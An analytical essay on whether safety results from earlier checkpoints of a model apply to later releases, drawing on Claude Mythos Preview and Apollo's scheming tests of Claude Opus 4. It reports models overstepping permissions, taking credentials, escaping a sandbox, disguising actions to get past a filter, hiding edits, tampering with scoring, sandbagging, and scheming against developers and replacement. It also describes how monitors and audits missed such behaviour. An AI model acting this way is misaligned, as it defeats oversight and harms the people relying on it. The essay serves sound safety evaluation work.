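# Can earlier versions of an AI model show whether a later version is dangerous?

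## What is a model version, and what can be claimed from one to the next?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and a developer can save a copy at any step. A company therefore makes a series of slightly different models before the one it sells. Its staff work with some of them, outside testers get others, and the company keeps changing the model after release.

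Safety findings are about particular models in that series. If an early model did something dangerous, customers will want to know whether the model they get would do it too. If every model so far has behaved well, the question is how much can be inferred from that about the next one. Developers publish positions on both questions, sometimes about the same model in the same week.

### One training run, many versions

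Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is an erratic assistant. Post-training, which covers all later training, shapes how the model behaves. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. OpenAI, for instance, uses reinforcement learning to teach models such as GPT-5.6 to reason at length before they answer.

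A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. A version is a checkpoint that someone tests, uses or releases. The final version is the one the developer releases and describes in a system card, its published report on the model's capabilities and safety tests.

A short note in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model given to a limited group of partners in April 2026, shows that one name can cover several versions. Anthropic took snapshots at various points in training and also had a "helpful only" variant without any safeguards. The results in the card come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on, "unless otherwise stated", but there are substantial exceptions. The section on alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends) describes misbehaviour by earlier snapshots. Some of the analyses of catastrophic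 risk use the helpful-only variant. The outside experts who tested the model's hacking skills had an early snapshot. Anthropic's own staff had begun to use an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the date on the card. Readers therefore have to check which set of weights "Claude Mythos Preview" refers to each time the name appears in the card.

Versions also branch. OpenAI made codex-1, the first model behind its coding agent Codex, by training its reasoning model o3 further on real programming tasks, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). A predecessor and its successor can be two checkpoints a few days apart in one training run, or two releases that have little in common beyond their developer's methods. Even checkpoints close together can differ in ways that matter. In a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic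 (2025) noted that the alignment of Claude Opus 4 was still improving rapidly when training stopped. A checkpoint from shortly before the end would have looked less aligned than the final one.

A product can change after release while keeping the same name. The changelog in Anthropic (2026) records that the company replaced the Claude Fable 5 safeguard covering work on developing frontier language models. The new safeguard triggers a fallback to one of the company's Opus models. A customer who typed the same request before and after that change could therefore have received answers from two different models.

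### The weights and the system around them

Customers almost never use a model's weights alone. A deployed system also includes standing instructions, filters that block some requests or answers, and tools the model can use to act, such as a web browser or a command line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users. A test of what the weights contain about biology therefore applies to both products, but a test of which requests get an answer applies only to the product tested. Instructions alone can also change how a model behaves. Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its public chat site, where the standing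 instructions include guidance on safety.

Tools may matter more than either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a bare model's answers about imagined situations are a poor guide to what the same model does as an agent. One of their examples is a short question that asks whether the model would secretly copy itself to escape replacement. An agent in a real office would have to infer from chat messages, emails and files that it was being replaced, and could respond by doing almost anything a person can do at a computer. They acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that the empirical question remains open. But if they are even partly right, applying a test result to ordinary use of the same weights already requires an argument, and applying it to different weights requires another.

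### Capability and propensity

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities. A capability is something a model can do when it tries or when someone makes it try. A propensity is how often it does something of its own accord in a given kind of situation. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a biological weapon but always decline when asked.

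The distinction matters because developers apply findings about skills and findings about misbehaviour to later versions differently. In the Mythos Preview card, the early snapshot completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic draws its conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview in general, not only about that snapshot, but it attributes severe misbehaviour to earlier versions.

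There is a reasonable case for this, since developers aim much of post-training at behaviour and don't expect it to remove skills. Anthropic has said that an unexplained decline in risky skills during training would probably prompt an investigation into whether the model was underperforming on purpose. But assuming that a bad tendency has gone requires better evidence than assuming that a skill has persisted, because a developer that is wrong about the tendency will be too careless with the new model, while one that is wrong about the skill will be too careful.

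### Two inferences

The continuity argument is that a new model is probably safe because similar earlier models proved safe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the Mythos Preview card, states it in full. Anthropic reasons that its earlier models lacked the skill to hide harmful goals throughout very heavy use, so warning signs would have appeared if they had consistently pursued such goals, and none did. It concludes that its way of making models tends to produce models without such goals, and that a new model with broadly similar traits probably lacks them too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.6, and restated the claim in its broadest form, that any near-future model from the current training process is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous goals of this kind. Anthropic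 gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview than before because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases.

The claim of confinement is that a dangerous behaviour occurred in earlier versions and does not occur in the final one. Anthropic came close to making this claim in the Mythos Preview card. It wrote that all the severe incidents of reckless action it had observed involved earlier versions, but added that the tendencies did not seem "completely absent" from the final model.

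The continuity argument works only if the change between two versions had little effect on the behaviour in question, while the claim that a behaviour was confined to the earlier version works only if the change reduced it. Anthropic made both arguments about one model in April 2026, applying the first to hidden long-term goals and the second to reckless shortcuts on difficult tasks. These arguments are compatible because the same training could reduce the shortcuts without affecting long-term goals. But the earlier version's record cannot establish either conclusion by itself. Somebody has to examine the later version or explain why the difference between the two is irrelevant.

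Anthropic (2025) offers an unusually explicit attempt at such an explanation. After completing its case that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage, the company asked whether the case also covered three newer models. It listed thirteen claims on which the case depended and events that would undermine each one. One such event was the release of a new model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor. For Claude Opus 4.1, a moderate update, Anthropic states in six of the thirteen entries that the release changes nothing. These entries mostly concern the company's security and who relies on Claude. The others required facts about the new model, some of which Anthropic got by repeating its alignment tests in a lighter form. It concluded that the case covered Opus 4.1. It decided that the case did not cover Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, because Sonnet had new capabilities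 and both models showed more evaluation awareness, meaning recognition, stated or not, that they were being tested.

So Anthropic repeated less testing because the change was small, but it still tested. The company would skip a new audit only for very small patches, which use less than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning and which nobody expects to alter alignment. Its reason was that even a little fine-tuning can change how a model behaves.

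A claim of confinement is harder to support by explanation alone. An account of the retraining describes what the developer intended, but only the later version's behaviour can show whether the retraining achieved it. If the tests ran on a checkpoint from shortly before the final one, the developer also needs a reason to believe that the remaining training did not change the behaviour.

### A rate for each version

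The two inferences can be written as statements about rates. For a given behaviour and set of situations, p1 is the share of situations in which the earlier version shows the behaviour, and p2 is the same share for the later version. The continuity argument is that if p1 is close to zero, p2 is too. The confinement claim is that p1 was above zero and that p2 is zero, or so far below p1 that it no longer matters.

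Neither number means anything until someone states the set of situations. Take a coding assistant whose first version sometimes deletes files that the user wanted to keep. Suppose it does so in 1 of every 100 sessions in which a user asks it to tidy a folder, and never in any other kind of session. Suppose also that tidying makes up 1 in every 1,000 sessions. Then p1 is 1 in 100 for tidying and 1 in 100,000 for all use:

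1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

Both figures are correct. A company that measured the first version on tidying jobs and the second on all use would find a thousandfold improvement even if it had changed nothing. The mix of work can also shift. If customers come to trust the assistant and give it ten times as many folders to tidy, deletions per session rise tenfold even though the weights haven't changed.

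### The assistant that deleted files

Suppose the company retrains this assistant, releases it again and announces that the deletions were a problem with the old version. This could mean several things. The new version may leave wanted files alone in every situation. It may do so only in situations that resemble its training examples, and still empty a folder of photographs in others. Or the model may be just as likely to try to delete wanted files, but the product now asks the user to confirm before deleting anything. Confirmation is a good fix, but it protects only people who use the company's product with it switched on.

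OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across edits the user had made during a task. OpenAI trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. It also added instructions to one of its Codex products so that the model would raise such conflicts with the user first, and built a new test to measure the effect. The remedy changed both the model's weights and the system around them.

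Deletions came up again in July 2026 with a later model, GPT-5.6. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had investigated a handful of reports of unexpected deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). He described the cause as an honest mistake by the model, most common when users had given it full access and were running it without a sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what it can touch) or automatic review. Techzine reported that OpenAI responded with new instructions to the model, a push towards safer permission settings and further safeguards. The February training addressed conflicts with a user's edits, and these deletions arose in another way, so they don't show that the training failed. In the notation above, p2 may have fallen for one set of situations while another set, which nobody had singled out, kept causing losses.

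A buyer who is considering the retrained assistant would need to know at least the following:

- Which checkpoint did the company test, and is it the one that will answer the buyer's requests? The same goes for the instructions, tools and permissions in force during the tests.
- How often did the old version delete files, in what kind of session, and out of how many? If the company knows only about the cases that angry users reported, p1 could be much higher than it looks.
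- What did the company change? A buyer who runs the model inside their own software will get the new weights, but perhaps not the new instructions or the confirmation step.
- Did both versions face the same situations, including some that played no part in the retraining? At a rate of 1 in 100, fifty clean sessions prove very little.
- Could the new version have recognised the test as a test?
- What can the new version do, or what may it now touch, that the old one could not? An assistant that deletes files half as often but has access to the whole company's storage may be the worse purchase.
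- Will the company tell its customers when it next changes the weights or the safeguards under the same name?

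## What did Anthropic say about the earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview?

The best-documented claim of confinement concerns Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff worked with early versions for weeks, saw them take actions that alarmed the staff, and changed how they trained the model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published the system card and the Alignment Risk Update, which together give the main dates, the incidents, some rates and a carefully worded statement about which versions were responsible.

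### The 24-hour review

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. But Mythos Preview was turning out far more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic wanted some assurance that a misaligned version would not damage its internal systems. So for 24 hours it let only a small group test the first usable version, and kept that version out of its agentic tools, in which a model runs commands and edits files by itself.

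That group ran about a dozen quick assessments at once. One was an automated behavioural audit, in which an AI investigator puts the model into invented situations and a judge model scores how it behaves. The testers also examined a copy of the model whose awareness of being evaluated they had suppressed, and replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's coding agents. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys.

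The model refused the thefts even under pressure. In one test it received malicious instructions and told the user about them instead of following them. The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning unwanted aims that a model pursues consistently across situations. But they found that it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or knowingly submitted wrong proofs for hard mathematical problems. It was also better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Research leaders read the findings and lifted the block, and the version went into internal use on 24 February.

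### The incidents

Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In general, the model hit an obstacle while doing a difficult task for someone and went much too far to get past it. Several times, an earlier version got hold of credentials that staff had deliberately kept from it. Occasionally it tried this even after the surrounding software had warned it not to work around the obstacle. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results, it shut down all similar evaluations running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another employee wanted help with some code, and the model posted the result publicly, which the employee had not intended.

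In one behavioural test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a closed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then published details of its method, without being asked, on several websites that were hard to find but open to anyone. Anthropic stressed that the model showed no ability in this test to reach its own weights or any internal system.

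In a few cases, earlier versions also hid what they had done. In one, the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question in a way its instructions ruled out. It didn't disclose this, and reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate. In another, it found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then tried to keep the edits out of the record of changes. In a third, a safety filter blocked one of its actions. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, but tried to disguise the same action and triggered the filter again. Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity suggested that these versions registered their behaviour as deceptive at the time.

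Anthropic appears to describe the estimation incident twice in the card, and the accounts differ. In the first, the model tried to work out the answer independently. The second describes worse behavior: the model submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error around it to avoid suspicion. A reader can't tell which account is right.

### How often it happened

Anthropic published rates for many of these behaviours, but it used different units. A completion is one response from the model. A transcript is the record of a session and can contain many completions. A training episode is one attempt at a task during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also counted "interactions", but it does not define the term.

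| What the model did | Published rate | Unit | Seen in the final version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a restriction to finish a task | under 0.01% | completions | yes, to a lesser extent |
| Started a helper agent with wider permissions than the user probably intended | under 0.01% | completions | yes, to a lesser extent |
| Behaved in a clearly dishonest way | under 0.0002% | completions | no clear case |
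| Put confidential material on pages that outsiders could open | under 0.0002% | completions | yes, very occasionally |
| Tried to manipulate an AI judge of its work | fewer than 10 cases | none given | monitoring surfaced none |
| Did something it seemed to recognise as forbidden, then tried to hide it | under 0.001% | interactions | no clear case |
| The same, counting clear cases that automated monitoring found | under 1 in 1,000,000 | coding transcripts | no clear case |
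| Tried to get past network limits in training | about 0.05%, with success in about 0.01% | training episodes | not applicable |
| Widened its own access in training when blocked | about 0.2% | training episodes | not applicable |

The entries for the final version in the first two rows are based on a general remark. Anthropic said it had found the behaviours on its monitoring list in earlier versions and, to a lesser extent, in the final one. It then made exceptions for dishonesty and manipulating the judge.

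Most of the figures from internal use are upper limits, and a rate per completion can look much smaller than the equivalent rate per session. If the true rate of attempts to get around restrictions were as high as 0.01% of completions, about 1 in 100 sessions of 100 completions each would contain an attempt. The attempts were most common when the model lacked access that its task required or when a fault stopped it from working, so someone who has given the model too few permissions should expect more attempts than the average suggests. Anthropic similarly warns that cover-ups may be more frequent in settings that offer more opportunities for them.

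The two figures for hiding misbehaviour are hard to compare because one counts transcripts and the other counts completions. In a separate sample of 465 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the company counted about 2,700 turns by the model, or roughly six per transcript. If that is typical, and if a turn is about the same as a completion, then one cover-up in a million transcripts is one in about six million completions. The upper limit for clear dishonesty of all kinds is one in 500,000 completions, so the figures don't conflict. But a user can't tell from either how likely a cover-up is in a long, difficult session that has already gone wrong.

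The training rates are the highest in the table. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts. If there were 300,000, a rate of 0.01% would mean 30 successful attempts to reach the internet. The model used this access to download data that let it take a shortcut in its task. Telling the model to avoid widening its access did not always help.

### Why the tests missed the worst behaviour

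The 24-hour review did not catch the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in later internal use. In a retrospective, Anthropic concluded that the testers had not tested the model hard enough in long agentic sessions. Very long sessions are hard to simulate with the automated investigator. The worst behaviours were also rare, and something that happens once in 500,000 completions will usually not appear in a sample of 50,000. Few people had access, so the model was used for fewer kinds of work than it later would be. The short deadline encouraged the testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

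The restriction on access is the most awkward of these problems, because the review was supposed to establish whether many people could safely use the model, but the behaviour became visible only once many people were using it. A longer review would have helped testers catch rare behaviour, but a small group would still have struggled to reproduce the variety of a whole company's work. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, rehearse it on earlier snapshots, and run more tests inside the real tools.

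The automated audits that Anthropic runs throughout training had the same trouble with long sessions on networked computers. The monitoring of training had picked up related behaviour, including the attempts to get past network limits, which raised some concern. But Anthropic could not tell how this behaviour would carry over to real use, so it did not know how risky the model was when it first gave it to its staff. It has since let the audit's investigator connect the model to real tools on isolated computers, and start some scenarios from real sessions in which a model had behaved destructively.

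A separate exercise in the risk update showed a similar weakness. Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code, but to start doing so only after several sessions that shared one memory file. The alignment audit did not detect this model, although audits had caught the deliberately misaligned models in all earlier exercises. Anthropic's monitoring system did detect the harmful behaviour. An audit gives good evidence about how a model behaves in the situations the audit creates, but much weaker evidence about other situations, which is why Anthropic relied so heavily on what it observed during internal use.

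### What Anthropic changed in training

Anthropic adjusted the training at several points in response to the incidents, and its risk update describes the changes in general terms. Anthropic added several reinforcement-learning environments, which are artificial tasks with their own scoring. These tasks tempt the model to give itself extra access, use destructive means to clean up or to get around an obstacle, or expand a job beyond what the user wanted, and they penalise it for doing so. In some variants, the misbehaviour has already happened when the model takes over, and the training teaches it to admit what went wrong and avoid making things worse.

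The design of the new environments affects how much the later claim can be trusted. Anthropic did not copy the real situations where the incidents occurred or tune the new environments against its safety tests. If the final version behaves better in real use, it has probably learned something more general than the right answers to old cases. The new environments also do not reward the model for completing the task. Such a reward could have taught it to hide its rule-breaking better, which would look like an improvement to anyone who counted only detected violations.

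Anthropic believes that gaps in the training material were an important cause of the incidents, and the new training addressed those gaps. It also suspects that faults in existing environments contributed. Anthropic had found and fixed many faulty environments before training but had missed some, and it was correcting the remaining faults separately.

### What the claim covers

The card makes several statements about earlier and later versions, and they differ in strength:

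- All the severe incidents that Anthropic observed involved earlier versions.
- So did nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents.
- Anthropic found no clear case of a cover-up in the final version.
- The final version still takes reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings, and the tendencies behind the incidents "do not appear to be completely absent".

"Nearly all" implies that at least one significant incident involved the final version, but Anthropic doesn't say how many did or what happened. "No clear case" means there may have been unclear ones. Anthropic also wrote that the final model was greatly improved, which is a weaker claim than saying the problem was gone.

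*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, says that nearly all severe incidents occurred on earlier versions. That would mean the final version caused at least one severe incident, which Anthropic denied. Anthropic used "nearly all" for a wider group of incidents, and changing that to "all" would wrongly imply that the final version caused none of them.

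Anthropic revised both documents within days, the card on 8 April and the risk update on 10 April. Neither revision changed the account of the incidents, but the second clarified that Anthropic had stress-tested only one key component of its training monitor, not the full system. Anthropic published the card for the next Mythos model, Mythos 5, on 9 June. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* named "motivated reasoning" as one of the problems behind new incidents, including one with Mythos 5, and Anthropic separately reviewed four incidents in misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

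### What the final version still did

The clearest theme in staff feedback on the final version was that it kept working when it should have stopped and waited for a person. Anthropic regards this as a more common and less destructive form of the recklessness in the incidents. The final version also occasionally shared confidential information with colleagues through web pages that people outside the company could open. The transcripts showed no malicious intent, and Anthropic later added filters and other controls to prevent such leaks.

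The most troubling example comes from a formal test in which Anthropic had an AI grader look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a sample of runs that included 403 by the final version. The grader flagged twenty runs or parts of runs, all from the final version, and a researcher read them. In four, the model found a way to cheat but declined to use it on ethical grounds. In two, it thought about the question and then cheated. In another two, it tampered with the scoring so that it would always receive perfect marks.

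In another case, the model found the correct answers without permission and used them to build several unfairly accurate solutions. It submitted one that was less accurate than it could have been, because a nearly perfect score might look suspicious. Anthropic labelled this possible sandbagging but pointed out that the model's stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating, not to seem less capable. The model also cited a note in the task's code, which described this kind of cheating as interesting to observe, as a possible justification. Anthropic still found the pattern concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models.

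This run looks a lot like the estimation incident. Both times the model had an answer it should not have had and made its submission less perfect to hide that. Anthropic counts the first as a cover-up by an earlier version but lists the second elsewhere in the card, under sandbagging. The instructions in the estimation incident explicitly prohibited the method, and it happened in internal use, whereas the later run was part of an evaluation. Still, the later run seems to be in tension with Anthropic's statement that it had not seen the final version make the same kinds of attempts at deception. One run in 403 is a far higher rate than one session in a million, presumably because tests with a score to beat offer many more chances to cheat than ordinary work does.

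### Better behaved and more dangerous

Anthropic reports that every version of Mythos Preview it used, including the early ones, appeared to pose less risk than Opus 4.6, the model customers already had, on all the assessments that isolate a model's propensities. The company attributes the danger to the model's greater capability. A more skilled model does more damage when it goes wrong, its methods are harder for a casual observer to follow, and people trust it with more difficult work under less supervision. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still expose clients to more danger, because clients hire such a guide for harder climbs.

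The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that every version had better propensities is less consistent than this summary suggests. When Anthropic discusses the audit results, it attributes the increase in incidents mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to "incrementally worse behavior" in earlier versions. This is hard to reconcile with its introduction, which attributes the risk to capability and new uses rather than to any regression in alignment.

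Early versions of Mythos Preview also behaved worse than Opus 4.6 in two outside tests. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses, told competing models that only the most profitable would avoid being shut down. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive than Opus 4.6. It made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to dictate the competitor's prices. Another external partner placed a model partway through a research project that someone had already begun to sabotage, and Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage.

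Anthropic considers neither situation directly applicable to the risks it was assessing, because one was a game about profit and the other began with misbehaviour that the testers had written in. That is fair, but both tests still measure what the model tends to do in a given situation. So "every version was better" is true of Anthropic's own propensity tests, but not of every test in the card. Anthropic regretted that it could not give Andon Labs the final version.

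### Reasons for confidence and remaining doubt

After what it calls substantial investigation, Anthropic is fairly confident that the incidents were bad ways of completing a user's task and did not serve a hidden goal. Its monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions, but these were never subtle and often failed. In every training episode where Anthropic saw the model get past the network limits, the model used the access only to complete its task. When monitoring internal use, Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions and no deception planned over a long period.

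I would expect a model pursuing its own goals to leave different evidence, at least some of the time, and Anthropic relies on this reasoning.

 

The most valuable evidence comes from real internal use, because there was no test for the model to recognise. Anthropic also uses the record of earlier models as evidence, but gives it less weight than before. It concludes with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the serious kinds of sabotage Anthropic considered, and rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

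Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have tendencies that neither the tests nor internal use brought out but a new kind of internal use could. It also says that the recklessness it already knows about could cause lasting harm in an extreme case, for example if the model worked around a security restriction and left a permanent weakness behind. Anthropic urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse.

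Anthropic also warned that its assessment "does not trivially extend" to similar later models, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. This sensitivity makes it believable that a few new training environments improved the final version.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic does not say when the final version was ready or how many of its sessions had been monitored by the time the card was published. The incidents, the changes to training, the further training and the observation of the final version must all have happened in the six weeks between first internal use and publication, so Anthropic observed the final version for less than six weeks, possibly much less. Anthropic also does not break down its published rates by version. Without knowing how much each version was used, nobody outside the company can judge how much the absence of clear cover-ups means.

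Anthropic changed its monitoring during the same period. It monitors most but not all agentic use by its staff. AI monitors flag suspicious activity, a second stage discards most of the flags, and researchers read around 50 cases a week. During early use of Mythos Preview, one of the main monitors judged activity without reasoning first. Anthropic later replaced it with one that reasons, which did better on most of the test sets. But on seven internal transcripts that showed reckless behaviour or security risks, the old monitor caught six and the new one caught five. Seven transcripts are too few to show which monitor is better, but both monitors missed real cases.

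Anthropic also updates the second-stage filters regularly without measuring how this changes the share of real incidents they catch. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but the later stages brought neither to a researcher's attention, probably because they focus on more serious risks. A fall in reported incidents between versions could therefore be partly due to the monitoring, and nobody can tell from the published figures how much is due to the model itself.

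Anthropic's account of the training has similar gaps. The company has published the aims of the new environments, but not how many there were, how much training they involved or when it introduced them. It refers to "some of our most effective training interventions" without explaining how it measured the effect of each, and it withheld parts of the surrounding discussion to protect its intellectual property.

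## What happened when an early version and a later one took the same tests?

Anthropic observed the versions of Mythos Preview under different conditions. Giving two checkpoints the same tests removes most of those differences, and the result is more convincing if the tester is independent of the developer. Few such comparisons are public. The most complete one covers Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025.

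### Apollo's advice against the early snapshot

Before the release, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend), to assess an early snapshot. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot was also more proactive than older models in undermining its developers, and sometimes kept up a deception when questioned about it. In some runs it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself or tried to write programs that would spread by themselves. It would underperform on purpose if it learned that it would be taken out of service for scoring high.

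The snapshot deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, though. The snapshot's attempts would probably have failed in practice, and two older Claude models were better at sabotaging other AI models.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic published this advice in the Opus 4 system card and agreed with much of it, since its own staff had seen similar behaviour. It attributed the findings "largely but not entirely" to early snapshots deferring far too readily to harmful instructions in the system prompt (a model's standing instructions). Apollo had tested the model before Anthropic dealt with this problem.

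Anthropic also had reservations about the tests. Most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Unrealistic details, such as a company called SocialMedia Co., made the absolute level of risk hard to judge. Anthropic still called the increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning.

Early snapshots would help plan terrorist attacks or buy drugs and stolen identities on simulated black markets if the system prompt asked them to. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. Fortune reported that restoring the dataset had largely solved the problem, but Anthropic said it did not believe the omission was the only cause and that it had needed several different changes to the training.

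Anthropic ran some tests on both early and final versions. In one, the system prompt instructed the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. The early snapshots complied in almost every case, while the final version complied at the much lower rate of previous Claude models. Another test gave the model the opening words of a harmful answer and measured whether it would continue. An early snapshot did badly, but the final version was only slightly worse than older models.

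Training did not fix every problem. Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed one was already under way. Anthropic found that ordinary training had barely discouraged this. It added training specifically against the behaviour only at a very late stage, and the behaviour was still largely present in the released version.

### The missing retest

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final version. It believed that the model's behaviour in such scenarios was now "roughly in line with other deployed models". It based this belief mainly on its automated behavioural audit, which had explored similar scenarios.

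That audit overlapped somewhat with the training. Anthropic later explained that early alignment results had influenced how much training it devoted to harmlessness and to system prompts, and that it had used the audit's tools to create a few dozen training tasks. Anthropic was confident that this had not spoiled the audit, because the tasks were too few to teach the model much and had no noticeable effect even on the behaviours they targeted, and because the audit generates new scenarios as it runs. These are good reasons to think the model had not learned to pass the audit, though Anthropic was still evaluating changes it had made itself.

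Critics asked why Apollo had not checked the final version. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one contributor called it strange to hire Apollo, receive such a warning and then not hire it again for that version. The contributor thought that other companies did far worse, because they neither admitted the risks nor took reasonable precautions.

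The criticism is reasonable even if Anthropic's diagnosis was right, because a tester who keeps running into obvious failures will struggle to notice a subtler problem with another cause. Anthropic itself said that deference did not explain everything Apollo had found, and testing a version without that fault would have been the natural way to find out which problems remained.

### Apollo tests both checkpoints

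Apollo published the missing comparison four weeks after the release, with Anthropic's permission, in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025). The tests came from a suite Apollo had first published in December 2024. In these tests, the model typically works as an agent for an invented company and discovers a reason to deceive someone, such as a plan to replace it with a model that has a different purpose. Anthropic could hardly have trained the model directly on the tests because Apollo had not given it their full details, although the general method was public.

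Apollo used three settings:

- **Strong goal.** The prompt gives the model a goal, such as promoting renewable energy around the world, and tells it that nothing else matters.
- **Plain goal.** The prompt states the same goal without the emphasis.
- **No goal.** Apollo used this setting in only one task, a set of questions on which a model might deliberately do badly to avoid having its knowledge removed. Any scheming here must come from something the model learned in training.

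Apollo combined the plain-goal and no-goal results. For each condition, it then pooled the runs from seven tasks, counted how many involved scheming and compared the two checkpoints. The number of runs differed slightly between tasks.

When given a plain goal or no goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the early snapshot. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, did not overlap. The released version did better on five tasks and worse on one. In four tests it did not measurably scheme.

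With a strong goal, the overall rate did not change significantly. The released version did better on four tasks and worse on three.

Requiring that confidence intervals don't overlap is a demanding standard, so the halving is unlikely to be due to chance. For example, if the true rate had fallen from 20% to 10%, it would typically have taken about 190 runs of each checkpoint for the intervals to separate. The lack of a significant change in the strong-goal result is harder to interpret, because a real change may have been too small for the test to detect, and improvements on some tasks may have cancelled out deterioration on others. The results for single tasks are also less certain than Apollo's charts suggest. Apollo counted a change as significant if the released version's rate fell outside the interval for the early snapshot, which ignores the uncertainty in the released version's rate.

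### A fix that worked in one kind of situation

Apollo found no clear improvement where the instructions were most extreme. This is a little surprising if excessive obedience was the main problem, because correcting it should help most in those cases.

One possible explanation is that Anthropic's training dealt with plainly harmful instructions, while the goals Apollo gave the model sound harmless. An instruction to promote renewable energy above all else does not resemble a request to sell fentanyl, and the harm comes only from how the model chooses to pursue the goal. Training a model to refuse harmful instructions may not teach it to stay honest while it pursues a goal like this.

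Other training may also explain why scheming fell when the model was given a plain goal. Anthropic found that its earliest snapshots were erratic and tended to play characters with undesirable goals, while the final version was much more stable. A lot changed between the two checkpoints, so the comparison can't show which change reduced scheming.

The results also qualify Anthropic's belief that the final version was roughly in line with other deployed models. Even after the halving, Opus 4 schemed more often than any of the Sonnet models in Apollo's comparison. Anthropic based that belief on its own scenarios, which may have been less provocative than Apollo's.

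How much better the released version is in use depends on how people instruct it. Suppose that both versions scheme in 40% of tempting situations when they have a strong goal, and that without one the rate fell from 20% to 10%. (These figures are invented.) If a strong goal is present in 5% of tempting situations, the overall rates are:

Early snapshot: 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 20% = 21%

Released version: 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%

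That is a fall of nearly half. But if half of the situations include strong goals, the rate falls only from 30% to 25%. A company that builds an especially persistent sales agent might write a strong goal into every prompt and so get almost none of the benefit.

In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025), Apollo found that goals in the system prompt also had a significant effect on deception by OpenAI's GPT-5, so the influence of goals is not limited to Opus 4. Anyone who claims that retraining has reduced scheming should therefore report what goals the testers gave the model and how forcefully they stated them.

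### Apollo's doubts about its own advice

Apollo advised against deploying the early snapshot for three main reasons. With a strong goal, it schemed much more than any model Apollo had tested by then. It also schemed at least occasionally in almost every test with a plain goal. Finally, it was more determined and potentially more harmful than any model Apollo had seen. By the time of release, only the plain-goal result had clearly improved.

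Still, Apollo was unsure whether its advice had been adequate or overly cautious. It had not known how Anthropic had trained the snapshot, or what mitigations the company had applied or would add before release. It also found it hard to predict how behaviour in simple artificial scenarios would carry over to real use. Apollo explained that it had meant a "soft recommendation" against deploying the snapshot before further investigation and safety training. People had sometimes misunderstood this, and the original wording did not mention those conditions.

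Apollo offered a replacement, in which it would have predicted that everyday users were likely to experience some deception and asked Anthropic to investigate the cause and do more safety training before deploying the model. Apollo was particularly interested in why the model schemed without a strong goal.

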